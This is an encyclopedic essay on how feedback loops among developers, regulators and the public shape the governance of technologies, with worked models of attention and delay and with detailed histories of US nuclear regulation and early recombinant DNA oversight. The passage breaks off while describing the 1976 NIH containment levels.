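# Feedback loops and systemic shifts in the governance of transformative technologies

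## Developers, regulators and the public as one system

Feedback loops in technology governance are circles of cause and effect that link a technology's developers, its regulators and the public. Researchers use them to explain why the rules for a powerful technology can stay the same for years and then change within months. Governance includes laws, official orders and the limits that firms and professions set for themselves. A transformative technology changes how large parts of an economy or a society work. The usual examples are nuclear power, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence (AI).

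Baumgartner and Jones (2000) pointed out in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* that political scientists have tended to study either quiet periods in policy or upheavals. They wanted one theory to explain both, after seeing American policy on nuclear power, pesticides and smoking shift quickly.

Developers control what comes onto the market, including its design, price and release date, and they hold much of the information about how it behaves. Regulators (legislatures, agencies and courts) control what the law allows. The public controls demand and consent by buying or not buying products, accepting or protesting a nearby plant, and voting. Journalists and campaigners carry news between the groups. The groups also overlap, since a reactor engineer is a voter too and agencies often hire from the industries they oversee.

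Regulation changes what firms find profitable and what they disclose, and therefore the risks that the next rule must address. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) criticises most AI governance for relying on a one-way model, in which a technology causes harm and government responds.

### Loops, delays, thresholds and hysteresis

A feedback loop exists when a change in some quantity eventually comes round to affect that same quantity. In a reinforcing loop the change comes back as more change in the same direction. Solar panels are a familiar case: the more panels factories make, the better they get at making them, so prices fall and more people buy. The effect can be very large. According to Carbon Brief's *How ‘feedback loops’ and ‘non-linear thinking’ can inform climate policy* (2025), the world had over 700 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2020, more than ten times what outlooks from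 2006 had projected. (Political scientists say "positive feedback", which has nothing to do with whether the result is welcome. A bank run is positive feedback too.)

In a balancing loop, a change triggers a response that counters it, as when a thermostat turns on the heating in a cold room. Solar power also has a balancing loop. Solar farms in one region all produce during the same sunny hours, so each new farm lowers the price they all earn then and makes building another less attractive.

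A delay is the time between a cause and its effect inside a loop, like the seconds hot water takes to reach a shower head. A threshold is the level of pressure, or the number of others already acting, at which someone changes course. Many people in a theatre will stand to applaud only once half the row is standing. Protest works similarly, and Baumgartner and Jones note that movements tend either to fail utterly or to grow explosively once they pass such a threshold.

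Hysteresis means that undoing the cause of a change does not undo the change. A wool jumper that shrinks in a hot wash does not grow back in a cold one. Something similar happens in politics when a government sets up an agency during a scare. Baumgartner and Jones observe that such agencies outlast the public concern, and that their procedures continue to favour their designers' goals.

### Five loops

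Each link in a loop either raises or lowers the next quantity. A lowering link also works in reverse, so if strict rules reduce use, lighter rules increase it. Two lowering links in one loop therefore cancel out, so a loop with an even number of them (or none) is reinforcing, and a loop with an odd number is balancing.

In the industry-growth loop, wider use of a technology increases the number of firms, workers and users who depend on it. This raises political support for the technology, which makes the rules less strict. Less strict rules allow wider use, so the loop reinforces itself. Scholars have argued most over the link from industry to rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) restates the economist George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture, in which rules come to reflect the wishes of industry because an industry has more resources, and more at stake in any given rule, than a scattered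 public. A model by another economist, Sam Peltzman, which Baumgartner and Jones summarise, includes a counterweight, because an official who leans too far towards business drives consumers to back a rival. That works only if consumers notice, and they may not if most people never think about the technology.

The industry-decline loop begins when stricter rules or lost customers make an industry smaller and less united. The industry then puts up less resistance to regulation, so it soon faces even stricter rules. This is nearly the growth loop in reverse, except that a rule can also split an industry without shrinking it, if the firms that can comply cheaply stop defending the firms that cannot.

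Every link in the attention loop raises the next variable. News coverage raises public concern, concern leads politicians to make more statements, and their statements increase coverage. Baumgartner and Jones give gun control as an example and add that a lawmaker's decision to act can depend on a threshold. A school shooting may not change anyone's view of how serious the problem is, but it can change what each lawmaker expects the others to do. A lawmaker who would not spend months on a hopeless bill may join one that looks likely to pass. They call such an occasion a focusing event, a sudden and visible event that draws public and official attention at the same time.

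Two balancing loops counteract these. In the incident-response loop, use of the technology increases harm, harm raises concern, concern leads to stricter rules, and stricter rules reduce use or make each use safer. Any of these links can be weak. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares how the governments of the United States, Colombia and Australia consulted their citizens on AI, and concludes that policymakers were not really listening.

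The reassurance loop is shorter. Concern leads firms or governments to take visible action, which lowers concern and the pressure for further rules. Visible action can have this effect even if it makes nothing safer. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this effect in American environmental policy by telling voters, activists and government officials about voluntary programmes that companies had joined. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less eager for tough regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry took part.

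*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by Egorov and Harstad, presents a game-theory model in which a firm regulates itself to head off public rules, while activists keep up a boycott to make those rules more likely. Public opinion also responds to government action. Christopher Wlezien's *The Public as Thermostat* reported in 1995 that Americans' preferences for more or less spending move against changes in policy, so when government does more, demand for still more falls.

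All five loops can run at once, though the literature is divided on this. Baumgartner and Jones write that positive and negative feedback do not operate simultaneously on the same issue. Modellers of feedback systems usually assume that they do, and that the strongest loop changes over time. *A systematic scoping review evaluating sugar-sweetened beverage taxation from a systems perspective* applies the modellers' view to taxes on sugary drinks, which various governments have introduced, raised or repealed. This view seems more useful for technology. Public alarm and newspaper coverage can reinforce each other while a firm's safety pledge is already calming people down, and the outcome depends on which effect is faster.

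### How attention multiplies

The attention loop lends itself to arithmetic. Suppose that one unit of attention, say a prominent news story, leads to g further units: a senator comments, a rival paper reports the comment. Each of those leads to g more. The total is then

1 + g + g² + g³ + …

and for any g below 1 it settles at 1/(1−g). To see why, call the total T. Multiplying every term by g gives the same series without its opening 1, so gT = T − 1, which rearranges to T = 1/(1−g). At g = 0.5 an initial unit ends as 2 units. At g = 0.9 it ends as 10, nine of which come from attention feeding on itself. At g = 1 every round is as large as the one before and the total grows without limit; above 1 the rounds get bigger. Something outside the formula has to stop it then. Readers tire, a war pushes the story off the front page, or the government acts.

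| g | Total from a shock of 1 | Total from a shock of 2 | Total from a shock of 1 if g rises by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.94 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 100 |

Doubling the shock doubles the total attention, whatever the strength of the feedback, g. Raising g by 0.05 increases the total by about 11 per cent if g starts at 0.5, doubles it at 0.9, and multiplies it by six at 0.94. When g is above 0.5, a one per cent rise in g adds more attention than a one per cent rise in the size of the shock. An accident that draws little attention in one year can therefore dominate politics in another, even if the later accident is no worse, because an approaching election or organised campaigners have raised g.

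In finance, Filimonov and Sornette's *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012) fitted a model with this same multiplier to price changes in a heavily traded contract on the S&P 500 share index. They estimated that outside news accounted for about 70% of the changes in 1998 and less than 30% from 2007 on. So g rose from roughly 0.3 to above 0.7, and the number of price changes that one piece of outside news produced in total rose from about 1.4 to more than 3.3. The review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) confirms the formula but describes a debate over how best to estimate g.

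The model also includes chance, and g is an average. A chain can still die out early by luck when g is above 1, so a shocking incident that led nowhere does not prove that g was low. Public attention is also harder to count than trades, and g probably changes while a story runs. The formula is most useful as a reason to examine the state of the system before the shock.

### Rules that arrive late

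Delay causes a different problem, because balancing loops with a lag tend to overshoot their target and then undershoot it. A bather who finds the shower cold turns the tap towards hot. The water stays cold because the pipe is still full of cold water, so the bather turns the tap further. When scalding water arrives, the bather turns the tap back too far. Sterman (2015), in *Booms, Busts, and Beer*, lists the shower in a table with stop-and-go traffic and the boom and bust of pig farming, which are also balancing loops with a lag.

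Legislation can behave in the same way. Imagine a country that needs ten safety inspections a year at each plant and starts with none. Each year that fewer than ten are in force, parliament passes a law adding four more, which takes effect two years later. Four inspections are in force in the third year, eight in the fourth and twelve in the fifth, when parliament stops. The law passed in the fourth year then takes effect in the sixth, bringing the total to sixteen. If parliament had counted the laws it had already passed, it would have stopped at twelve.

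Sterman argues that such swings occur because people act on the gap they currently see and ignore corrections already under way, so a delay alone does not make them inevitable. In politics that behavior may be hard to avoid. A minister may know that last year's law has yet to take effect, but voters who have just seen another accident on the news want action now. The resulting overshoot builds support for loosening the rules, and the loosening can also come late.

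### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the worst case of delay in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to control early in its life, but nobody then knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote from the book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). The incident-response loop starts only after harm appears, while the industry-growth loop is already running, so by the time people become concerned there are factories, jobs and habits to defend. Writers on AI still start from this problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), for example, pairs it with the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change.

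Commentators disagree about how to respond to this dilemma. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue for being ready to act early on limited information, because the case for forceful measures can weaken over time. Closing borders, for example, does more good before an epidemic has spread than after. In a 2018 post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, Adam Thierer objected that people who invoke the dilemma tend to want developers to prove in advance that their technologies are safe from hypothetical harms, and rarely say how that would work.

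The objection applies more to some of Collingridge's followers than to Collingridge, whose main advice was to prefer technologies and decisions that are easy to reverse. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he looked for, including long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. A society that builds many small plants can reconsider them one at a time.

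On its own, the dilemma predicts that control only gets harder. It does not explain why governments sometimes clamp down on a technology that has been entrenched for decades. The attention loop and the industry-decline loop are more likely explanations.

### What counts as a systemic shift

A change in governance is a systemic shift if it alters the kind of rules or who makes them, is large relative to its trigger, and lasts after the trigger has faded.

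A change passes the test of kind if the rules now work differently or come from someone else. Replacing voluntary reporting with a licence passes, as does moving a decision from an expert agency to a ballot, but doubling a fine does not. The test of proportion compares an event with earlier ones of similar size. If three comparable accidents led to no change and the fourth led to sweeping changes, the fourth accident cannot be the whole explanation. A change passes the test of persistence if the new rules still stand once news coverage and public concern have returned to roughly their previous levels, so an emergency ban that lapses after a year fails.

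A change can pass all three tests without any feedback. An election fought over taxes may bring in a government that happens to dislike the technology, or evidence of harm may pile up until the responsible agency acts. To establish a loop, one must show that the effect later influenced its cause. For the attention loop, coverage must come first, followed by a rise in concern, statements by politicians, and further coverage that those statements produced. If coverage and concern rise together only because accidents are becoming more frequent, there is no loop between them.

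The shape of a burst of attention gives some help. Searches for "tsunami" jumped overnight after the Asian disaster of December 2004 and faded slowly, while searches for a Harry Potter film climbed for weeks before its release and fell away almost symmetrically. Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, looked for the same signatures in the daily views of nearly 5 million YouTube videos. About 90% showed little activity or looked random. The remaining half a million or so had bursts of three kinds:

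- Attention that people passed on to one another built up before the peak and died away very slowly.
- An outside shock to an audience that was not inclined to share the video gave a sudden spike and a fast fall, with at least 80% of all views on a single day.
- An outside shock to an audience that was "ripe", meaning that g was close to 1, gave a sudden spike and a slow fall.

The ripe audience is the pattern to look for after an accident or a scandal, when a real shock is followed by people reacting to one another. The attention curve alone cannot confirm this pattern, because a rising death toll or an official inquiry can also prolong coverage and produce a similar curve. Telling them apart requires reading the later stories to see whether they report new facts about the event or reactions to the earlier coverage.

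## American nuclear power, 1946 to 1989: from promotion to standstill

The rules for American nuclear power changed little for most of the 1950s and 1960s. Between about 1968 and 1979, the industry lost its friendly regulator, its sponsors in Congress and most of its new business. Political scientists treat the case as a model of how feedback produces long stability and then sudden change, while many energy economists think the industry simply ran out of customers.

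### One agency with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear technology a near-monopoly of the federal government. The five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the program, chiefly to make weapons. Congress opened the field to private companies with a second Act in 1954, although forecasts showed no urgent need for the electricity. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute Congress's hurry mostly to fear that the Soviet Union or Britain would get ahead in civilian reactors.

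The 1954 Act left the AEC responsible for making weapons, promoting commercial reactors and protecting the public from the reactors' hazards. The agency usually put promotion ahead of protection. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that the new industry would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

Congress oversaw the AEC through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The committee usually complained that the AEC was building reactors too slowly, rather than asking whether they were safe enough. In 1956 two of its members proposed a law ordering the AEC to build six pilot plants of different designs, and the bill narrowly failed.

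Licensing had two steps. A utility first applied for a construction permit, which the AEC could grant on "reasonable assurance" of safety while technical questions were still open. Once the plant was complete, the utility applied for a licence to operate it. Walker and Wellock report that officials knew it was disputable to allow construction before those questions were settled, but saw no other way to move fast with an immature technology. As a result, the AEC might not decide the hardest safety questions until the utility had paid for most of the plant.

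In one early licensing decision, the AEC leaned toward promotion and away from caution. In January 1956 a consortium led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it burns, on the shore of Lake Erie. The AEC granted the permit despite reservations from its own panel of outside safety experts, and even the Joint Committee protested.

Utilities were slow to take up the offer, even though the AEC paid for research and waived fuel charges for seven years, and Congress capped the industry's liability for accidents in 1957. EBSCO's short history of the programme counts only thirteen plants in operation by 1964, selling less than 1 per cent of the country's electricity. Price changed the market from 1963, when the manufacturers General Electric and Westinghouse began selling several plants at a fixed price and at a loss. Utilities took those prices as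 a sign of what later plants would cost. They had little reason to check, because they relied on the manufacturers' technical judgement and expected their regulated rates to cover any overrun.

*Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) describes the utilities, the AEC and the Joint Committee as a triangle in which each side had something to gain from the others. Together they also controlled most of the information. In 1965, the AEC updated its study of a worst-case accident but did not publish the update, which more than doubled the estimated damage, to $17 billion, and raised the estimated deaths more than eightfold.

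Opposition arose only near proposed sites. At Bodega Bay in northern California and Ravenswood in New York City, utilities gave up their plans after AEC staff signalled that a licence was unlikely. Such concessions probably helped keep the national arrangement stable, since they removed the local grievance without changing the rules. But the opponents came away convinced that the AEC was secretive, and some went on to build permanent organisations.

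### Policy image, venue and monopoly

Baumgartner and Jones gave the nuclear case a chapter in *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for a book that appeared in 1993. They published much of the analysis in a 1991 article, *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems*. Their account relies on three terms. A policy image is how people commonly describe and judge an issue. A venue is an institution with authority to decide the issue, such as an agency, a committee, a court or a state. A policy monopoly exists when a small group controls an issue through one dominant venue and one favourable image.

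In the 1950s nuclear power's image was of peaceful atoms and cheap electricity. The well-known prediction that electricity would be "too cheap to meter" came from the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, though Walker and Wellock say that neither the AEC nor the industry believed it. A good image brings a technology subsidies, and insiders then protect it by presenting the remaining questions as technical. Cairney (2011) explains in *Punctuated Equilibrium* that this makes outsiders lose interest or seem unqualified to take part. Excluded groups can try to change the insiders' minds or, if that fails, look for another venue where people see the issue differently, which political scientists call venue shopping.

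To find out when the nuclear monopoly failed, Baumgartner and Jones measured attention and tone separately. They counted articles in the *Readers' Guide*, an index to American magazines, and classed each title as good or bad news for the industry. They used a published index of congressional documents to count hearings and see which committees held them. They also drew on *New York Times* coverage, regulatory data, directories of associations and share prices. The project followed each of its issues for 50 to 80 years. *Studying Policy Dynamics*, by Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson, gives the span for hearings and magazines as the decades after the Second World War.

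The order of events matters more than any single count. In Cairney's summary, dissent among experts came first, followed by critical coverage, and by the 1970s negative articles had begun to outnumber positive ones. More congressional committees then took up the issue, and their hearings grew more hostile. Courts and state governments also became involved. These changes were well under way before the accident at Three Mile Island.

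The article calls the result "subsystem collapse". In a passage quoted in Hudson's *Subsystem collapse*, the term means a reorganisation that lets interests unfriendly to an industry "intrude in the policy process in critical ways".

The paper uses a deliberately simple method, plotting the trends and comparing them by eye. This can rule out some explanations, such as the accident having started all the changes, but it cannot show that magazine articles caused the hearings, because a growing environmental movement could have produced both.

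### How the monopoly broke up

The most damaging early critics worked for the AEC's own laboratories. From 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at Livermore in California, argued that the official limits on public exposure to radiation would allow many thousands of extra cancer deaths. The AEC disputed their figures, but *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* recounts how it gave ground in 1971 and proposed much tighter standards for what plants could release. Local opponents could now cite nuclear scientists, which made it harder to claim that only unqualified people had doubts.

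Opponents also appeared more often at licensing hearings. Benson cites a contemporary estimate that formal interventions against permits became "more the rule than the exception" from about 1968.

In July 1971, the courts became a new venue for challenging nuclear power. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland had sued the AEC under the National Environmental Policy Act, a recent law that required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. A federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had to write its own environmental impact statement for each plant and could not rely on the utility's reports. The AEC also had to consider effects other than radiation, such as the effect of warm cooling water on a bay. Reactor licensing then stopped for eighteen months while the AEC rewrote its procedures.

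The AEC chose not to appeal. President Nixon had just appointed a new chairman, the economist James Schlesinger, who told an industry audience that October not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social and commercial battles". The AEC's attitude thus changed partly because of Schlesinger's appointment and partly because of the court's ruling.

The next dispute was over emergency cooling. A reactor that loses its normal cooling water needs a back-up supply within moments, or its fuel will melt. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, argued that nobody had shown that the back-up systems worked, and in January 1972 the AEC opened hearings on its standard for them. The hearings ran for about eighteen months and produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony. One of the main challengers was Daniel Ford, an economics graduate in his twenties, who spoke for an alliance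 of sixty groups. According to Benson, the most damaging charge against the AEC was that it had silenced doubters on its own staff. The AEC eventually tightened the standard and, unusually, applied it to reactors that already had licences.

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. In January 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety and another agency took over promotion. *The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, a law-journal article, questioned whether the new regulator would really guard the public interest. The doubt was reasonable, because much of the staff and the two-step licence carried over from the AEC. A 1978 article in the archive of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the licensing framework had barely changed since the 1950s and that its stability had become "a major cause of instability".

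Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977, after the committee had lost a series of votes and several of its longest-serving members in the 1976 elections. Its work passed to committees with fewer supporters of the industry.

The states had little formal power at first. Federal law reserved radiation safety for the federal government, though the states shared authority over the environment. State politicians therefore worked through land use, electricity prices and nuclear waste. In 1976 campaigners in California put a measure on the ballot to severely restrict reactors. Shortly before the vote, the legislature passed milder laws, one of which barred new plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. Voters then rejected the ballot measure by about two to one. This looks like the reassurance loop, in which visible action lowers the demand for more. But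 the milder law was enough to stop new reactors in the state, because the federal government did not approve a disposal method.

Six other states voted down similar measures that autumn. Polls through most of the 1970s found that more people supported new plants than opposed them. Organised minorities with access to courts and hearings broke the monopoly.

Benson's records show how much slower licensing became. The table gives average review times.

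| | Construction permit | Operating licence |
|---|---|---|
| Review finished before the 1971 ruling | 14 months | 21 months |
| Under review when the ruling came | 40 months | 46 months |
| Application filed after the ruling | 33 months | trend kept rising in the 1970s |

The ruling cannot account for all of this. Reviews were already lengthening in the late 1960s, and operating licences kept taking longer to issue long after the AEC had learned to write impact statements. Opponents also rarely won. Linda Cohen's 1979 study, as summarised by Benson, found that hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections. Yet hearings that included objections about accidents took about eleven months longer than others in the same year, while procedural objections made no measurable difference. Cohen concluded that the regulators were slow mainly because they were unsure about safety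 themselves. Benson's own data are consistent with this, since reactors with 1 per cent longer operating reviews later reported about 0.4 per cent fewer minor safety incidents, though Benson does not claim to prove cause and effect.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

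For several days neither the company nor the NRC could say clearly what was happening. The governor advised pregnant women and small children nearby to leave, and far more people left than that. News coverage did not help them judge the risk. An official task force found that reporting on radiation had been "abysmally inadequate", often as useless as a baseball score without the teams' names (Los Angeles Times, 1994). J. Samuel Walker, who joined the NRC as a historian that June, recalls in *Three Mile Island* (2004) that when he went home to visit, an acquaintance asked him in a none-too-friendly tone what the agency expected him to do for it.

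The NRC issued no new licences until February 1980. It then required better training, better control rooms and local emergency plans. Utilities founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. Support for new reactors fell, and during the 1980s opponents outnumbered supporters. In *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak* (1983), Lichter described how hearings multiplied and grew sharper in tone as opinion turned against nuclear power. The attention loop would produce this pattern, but one serious accident would increase both concern and the number of hearings even without a loop.

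In an earlier accident, in October 1966, fuel partly melted in the Lake Erie breeder, which the AEC had approved over its experts' reservations. The next year utilities ordered more reactors than in any year before, and Congress left the AEC as it was. The breeder was smaller than the reactor in the 1979 accident, the damage was slighter, and nobody fled. But a partial meltdown near Detroit would surely have had larger consequences in 1979, when critical experts, experienced campaigners and hostile committees were ready to use it.

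### Orders and cancellations

The numbers below follow the count kept by the US Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office.

| Year | Ordered | Cancelled | Year | Ordered | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 7 | 0 | 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1966 | 20 | 0 | 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1967 | 29 | 0 | 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1968 | 16 | 0 | 1980 | 0 | 15 |
| 1969 | 9 | 0 | 1981 | 0 | 9 |
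| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 1982 | 0 | 18 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 1983 | 0 | 6 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 1984 | 0 | 6 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 1985 | 0 | 2 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 1986 | 0 | 2 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 1987 | 0 | 0 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 1988 | 0 | 3 |

Orders peaked in 1973 and had all but stopped by 1975, four years before Three Mile Island. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. (Older orders kept arriving, so the number of working reactors still rose from about 70 in 1979 to about 110 in 1989.)

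People in the industry knew this at the time. *Nuclear Power in America after Three Mile Island (1979)*, a paper dated sixteen days after the accident, described an industry already in doubt for "primarily economic" reasons: lower demand forecasts, longer construction times and rising costs. It also described political opposition as a growing but still local problem.

Slower growth in demand can by itself explain much of the standstill. American electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year before the oil crisis of 1973 and by about 3 per cent a year for the rest of the decade. A utility with 10 gigawatts of power stations, planning ten years ahead at 7 per cent growth, would expect to need 19.7 gigawatts and order 9.7. At 3 per cent it would need only 13.4. If the forecast changed after it had placed the larger order, it would have 6.3 gigawatts too many on the way, so it would order nothing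 more for years and start cancelling. Utilities also cancelled coal plants in these years.

This is the overshoot that long delays produce, and it requires no regulators, protesters or journalists.

Money also became dearer. Interest rates rose through the 1970s and passed 15 per cent for some borrowers in the early 1980s. A reactor earns nothing until it runs, so interest piles up on the unfinished plant. If a utility spends evenly over T years and borrows at a rate r, a dollar spent with s years still to go grows to e^(rs) by opening day. Averaging that over the whole construction period multiplies the basic cost by

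(e^(rT) − 1) / (rT).

| Interest rate | 5 years to build | 12 years to build |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.17 | 1.46 |
| 10% | 1.30 | 1.93 |

Raising the interest rate from 6 to 10 per cent adds 13 per cent of the basic cost to a plant that takes five years to build. Stretching construction to twelve years at 6 per cent adds 30 per cent. Doing both adds 77 per cent, far more than the sum of the separate effects. People who argue over whether regulation or interest rates caused the industry's collapse often overlook this interaction. Slow licensing was much more expensive in 1980 than it would have been in 1965, and high interest rates added more to the cost of reactors than to the cost of anything a utility could build quickly.

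In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, wrote that the "present nuclear era is drawing to a close". One of its examples was a plant in Washington state that its owners had postponed when it was 60 per cent complete, after spending $2.1 billion on it.

### Did stricter rules raise the costs?

If stricter rules made reactors so expensive that utilities stopped ordering them, then the industry's economic collapse had a political cause. The usual evidence is the overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built in a single night and so incurred no interest. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compiles this figure for 349 reactors in seven countries.

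The overnight cost of American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident rose by about 23 per cent a year, from $600–900 per kilowatt of capacity to about $1,800–2,500, in 2010 dollars. Reactors still under construction at the time of the accident cost between $1,800 and $11,000 per kilowatt. Costs rose much less in other countries, and in South Korea they fell. Lovering and colleagues concluded that rising costs are not inherent to the technology.

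Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that the study had selected its data unfairly, that early demonstration reactors distorted the trends, and that overnight cost leaves out the cost of delay. The interest table suggests they were right about delay, at least for the United States. Their objections do less to undermine the study's findings on timing. All the estimates show American costs rising steeply before 1979, so the accident cannot have started the rise.

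None of this separates the effect of regulation from other causes. Charles Komanoff tried to do so in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981). He found that the real cost of building a nuclear plant rose by 142 per cent between 1971 and 1978, while that of a coal plant rose by 68 per cent. Inflation in the building trades would have raised both costs, so much of the gap probably came from something specific to reactors. Komanoff argued that regulators tightened standards as the number of reactors grew, to stop the total risk from growing with it.

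Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) broke down nuclear construction costs by item in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*. More than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" items such as engineering services and worker supervision, rather than from reactor hardware. Later plants of a given design tended to cost more than the first one, the reverse of what happens with solar panels. The team also found that safety rules explained only part of the rising cost of containment buildings, the thick shells around reactors, and that falling worker productivity contributed too.

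It is still uncertain how much of the cost increase was due to regulation. When a rule changes halfway through construction, crews have to wait for new drawings, and the delay appears in the accounts as poor productivity, as do delays caused by bad management. Regulation seems to have been a large cause of the increase, but not the only one. Orders collapsed within about two years, after costs had already been rising for seven or eight, so the slump in demand better explains the timing of the collapse.

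### Where feedback is needed

Political feedback therefore explains little of why orders ended in 1974 and 1975. Slower demand, high interest rates and a long queue of plants already on order would have caused a slump anyway. But these pressures do not fully explain how deep the slump went or how long it lasted, because countries under similar pressure made different choices. France faced the same oil crisis and slowdown, yet Jasper (1990) notes in *Nuclear Politics* that it built even more reactors than it needed. French opponents had few courts, state governments or independent committees to turn to. Sweden finished its planned plants and then decided to phase them out.

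The political reversal began with the Calvert Cliffs ruling and the cooling hearings of 1971 to 1973, while reactor orders were climbing to their record. The industry-decline loop, in which weak industries attract stricter rules, therefore cannot explain how it started. Growth is a likelier cause. Each new site brought new neighbours and another hearing, and the new reactors were much larger than the ones the AEC had experience with. This resembles the incident-response loop, with Komanoff's nervous regulators as the link, except that the trigger was worry about accidents before a major accident had happened.

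The spread of opposition from one institution to the next is the hardest development to explain without feedback. The court's ruling gave opponents more ways to intervene in licensing. The hearings exposed the staff's doubts, which damaged the AEC in Congress. Congress then moved the issue to less friendly committees, which gave opponents still more places to be heard. Benson quotes the sociologist Christian Joppke's view that activists and legislators reinforced each other, because activists gained access and legislators gained popularity. Each step made the next one easier, and the documents show participants using the earlier steps.

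A serious objection is that general distrust of industry and government might have ended the nuclear monopoly without a feedback loop specific to nuclear power. Pesticide makers lost their protected position in the same years, and the environmental law behind Calvert Cliffs was not about reactors. *Nuclear Energy (2006)*, which applied the theory to Britain, found partial support for the interplay of image and venue but judged the model weak on external events, and the same criticism applies here. General distrust probably explains why the reversal came around 1970, but it does not explain why an argument about cooling pumps ended with the abolition of an agency.

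The industry-decline loop is more plausible for the later 1970s. Research cited by Benson found that after protests near a nuclear plant, state regulators tended to allow its owner a lower rate of return. Lower returns make investors wary and leave a utility with less to spend on defending itself. There is little evidence for the last step in the loop, in which a weaker industry leads to stricter rules, because the accident also led to stricter rules at the same time.

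The shift persisted after its causes had eased. Interest rates fell during the 1980s and electricity demand grew again. In 1989 the NRC offered utilities a single licence for construction and operation, which removed the risk of finishing a plant and then failing to get permission to run it. Utilities still ordered no reactors for the rest of the century, partly because there was spare capacity and partly because they remembered that state regulators had refused to let them charge customers for some of their worst cost overruns.

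A federal safety rule gave local governments a way to oppose the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island. After Three Mile Island, the NRC made emergency planning for the surrounding area a condition of an operating licence. Local officials had never had a say over reactor safety, but they could now withhold their cooperation in that planning. Suffolk County decided that people could not evacuate Long Island in time and refused to take part, and New York State backed the county. In 1989 the utility agreed to hand over the finished plant, which had cost more than $5 billion, for one dollar.

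## Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1984: an alarm that subsided

Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, which kept its worst accident estimates out of print, the scientists who developed recombinant DNA published their worries before anyone was harmed. Their warning led to national alarm, a citizens' inquiry and more than a dozen bills in Congress. By the early 1980s, however, most of the restrictions had gone and an industry was growing around the technique.

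Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species. An enzyme cuts the DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA that the same enzyme has cut. Researchers usually put the joined molecule into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which copies it each time it divides and may also make the protein that the foreign gene encodes.

### The scientists' own moratorium

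In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course about a plan to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. The instructor rang Berg to object, since *E. coli* lives in people, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Herbert Boyer described joining two plasmids, which are small rings of bacterial DNA, at a conference in New Hampshire, and someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA" (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg.

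The result was a letter in *Science* in July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid. The eleven signatories admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every laboratory complied.

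About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to end the pause. Berg chose the guests for their scientific expertise. Sixteen journalists also came, after agreeing to file no stories until the meeting ended. Most of the talk was technical until the third evening, when a panel of lawyers described negligence suits and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up writing the rules. Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the controversy, writes that this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers spent the night drafting a statement under which work would resume with safeguards and some experiments would stay off limits. The next morning, only four or five people voted against it.

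An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the following day. The full guidelines came out in June 1976 and matched each type of experiment to two kinds of containment:

- Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, with airlocks and a shower on the way out. A P3 laboratory kept its air pressure low so that air leaked in rather than out.
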